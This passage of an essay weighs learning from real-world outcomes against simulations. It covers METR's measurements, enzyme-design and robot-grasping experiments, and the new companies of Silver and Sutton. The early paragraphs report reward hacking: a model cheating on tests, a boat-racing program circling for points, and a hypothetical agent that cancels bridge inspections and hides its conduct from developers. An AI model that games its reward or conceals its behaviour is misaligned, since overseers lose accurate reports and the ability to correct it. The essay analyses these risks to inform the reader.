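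Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied with how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, and METR did not consider the figures robust.

Better tests would catch the stored answers. They would help less when the reward accurately measures a real outcome that isn't quite the one people want. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game in which players scored points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets over and over, crashing and catching fire. It scored about 20% more than human players and never finished the race.

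This is a serious objection to Silver and Sutton's proposal to reward agents with measurements from the world. Suppose the town rewards an agent for every month in which nobody reports damage to the bridge. The agent could earn the full reward either by repairing the bridge or by cancelling the inspections. Silver and Sutton would let users' satisfaction adjust which measurements count and by how much. But if the agent cancelled the inspections, the town's officials might be satisfied until the bridge failed, because they also rely on the reports to learn of damage. Adjusting the combination of measurements would also not solve the problem if every available combination led to bad behaviour when an agent pursued it hard enough.

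Developers usually notice such behaviour and change the reward, as OpenAI could with the boat. This becomes less reliable as agents get better at planning, because an agent that expects the change might hide what it is doing. The objection is not a reason to doubt that agents can learn how the world works from outcomes. The agent that cancels inspections may have an excellent model of the town, since it needs to predict both the bridge's condition and the officials' reactions, and the accuracy of that model makes the agent's goal dangerous.

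### Experiments on enzymes and robot arms

Some systems already learn from physical experiments. In 2024 Jacob Rapp, Bennett Bremer and Philip Romero built a program to design enzymes that tolerate more heat. It chose sequences to test using a statistical model of how an enzyme's sequence affects its stability. Robots then made the proteins, heated them and took measurements, and the program used the results to correct its model before choosing the next set. Four separate runs of the program each found enzymes that were at least 12°C more stable than the ones they started with.

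No expert judged the designs, and a persuasive explanation could not have improved the program's score. If an enzyme stopped working at a temperature the program had expected it to survive, the program had to revise its model. People still chose the goal and the pieces of sequence that the agents could combine.

The robots could test each design within hours, but many real experiments are slow or expensive. In 2018 Dmitry Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google trained robot arms to pick up objects by trial and error, with a reward for each successful grasp. The system picked up unfamiliar objects in 96% of attempts after learning from more than 580,000 grasps by real arms. By comparison, AlphaGo Zero played about eight times as many complete games of Go in three days.

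A model can't learn to design a bridge that lasts a century this way, because nobody can wait a hundred years for the reward or let many bridges collapse to find out which designs are unsafe. Engineers have to use earlier results, such as a test of one cable, and rely on a theory to connect the test to the bridge. Other fields have no agreed measurement at all. A court can decide a case without anyone finding out who was telling the truth, so an AI legal assistant has no outcome to learn from on that point.

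### Whether to train in simulated worlds

A simulation can provide millions of outcomes quickly and safely, but those outcomes depend on how its designers programmed it. If they copied an incorrect wind speed from the handbook, an agent could test a million simulated bridges without finding the error. Silver and Sutton themselves suggest that an agent searching for a stronger material could take its reward from a materials simulator. The reward would depend on the agent's choice, but only according to a program that people wrote.

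Sutton and Javed believe that simulations will always fall short. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. One of their arguments is that the world contains other agents. If two systems are equally complex, neither can hold a complete model of the other as well as everything else it needs to know. An agent therefore has to rely on approximations, and it has to keep learning because the best approximation depends on which part of the world it is in. Sutton says, for example, that no simulation would get the friction and wear in a robot's motors exactly right, and that it could hardly include other people's thoughts at all.

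This is a good argument for continuing to learn after training, but a weaker one against simulations, because a simulation can be useful without being complete. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube, varying physical properties such as friction and the size of the cube. Since the hand could not rely on any one set of values, it learned to adjust to whatever it encountered. The real hand then solved moderately scrambled cubes in 60% of attempts and the most difficult ones in 20%. The designers needed only a range of friction values that included the real one. But they had to know that friction mattered. Simulating a bridge at many wind speeds would not reveal the effects of rust if the designers had left rust out of the simulation.

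Sutton and Javed want agents to plan with models they have learned themselves. Several systems do this, although Sutton told Sequoia Capital that there were none and that he suspected someone would find a counterexample. MuZero, which Silver helped to develop, learned to plan in Go and chess without knowing the rules, and V-JEPA 2 planned a robot arm's movements using a model it had learned from video. Javed's narrower claim, that no system plans with abstract concepts it has discovered for itself, is easier to defend. V-JEPA 2, for example, needed people to supply pictures of intermediate steps.

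Silver shares much of Sutton's criticism of language models but disagrees with him about simulations. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to train agents inside them. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, he wants a system that keeps learning and discovers "the foundations of all knowledge" for itself. He faces a difficulty that he and Sutton described in their paper: earlier agents mastered games and other simulated tasks but did not move from closed problems with precise rewards to the open-ended problems of the real world.

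Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and several of Silver's former colleagues have joined the company, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. These deals show investors' confidence in Silver's record, but the company does not appear to have published a technical result yet.

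Sutton and Javed's company, Oak Lab, is newer and plans to stay small. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, it eventually hopes to run a trillion-parameter agent on only 20 watts of power, with all the learning and planning done in real time. Javed says this is impossible with current hardware, because storing that many parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He thinks it could become possible in five to ten years.

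Oak Lab does not appear to have published results either, but its founders can cite earlier work on one part of the plan. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn when they train on one task after another. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly replaces a few little-used units with new random ones, and networks trained this way kept learning. The method addresses an obstacle to learning from a lifetime of experience, but the work does not show that an agent can form its own concepts or plan with them, which Sutton and Javed consider the harder part.

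Javed expects the new approach to perform worse than existing systems before it performs better, and he gives this as a reason large companies won't pursue it. He may be right, but his prediction also means that disappointing results in the first few years would be only weak evidence against the idea.
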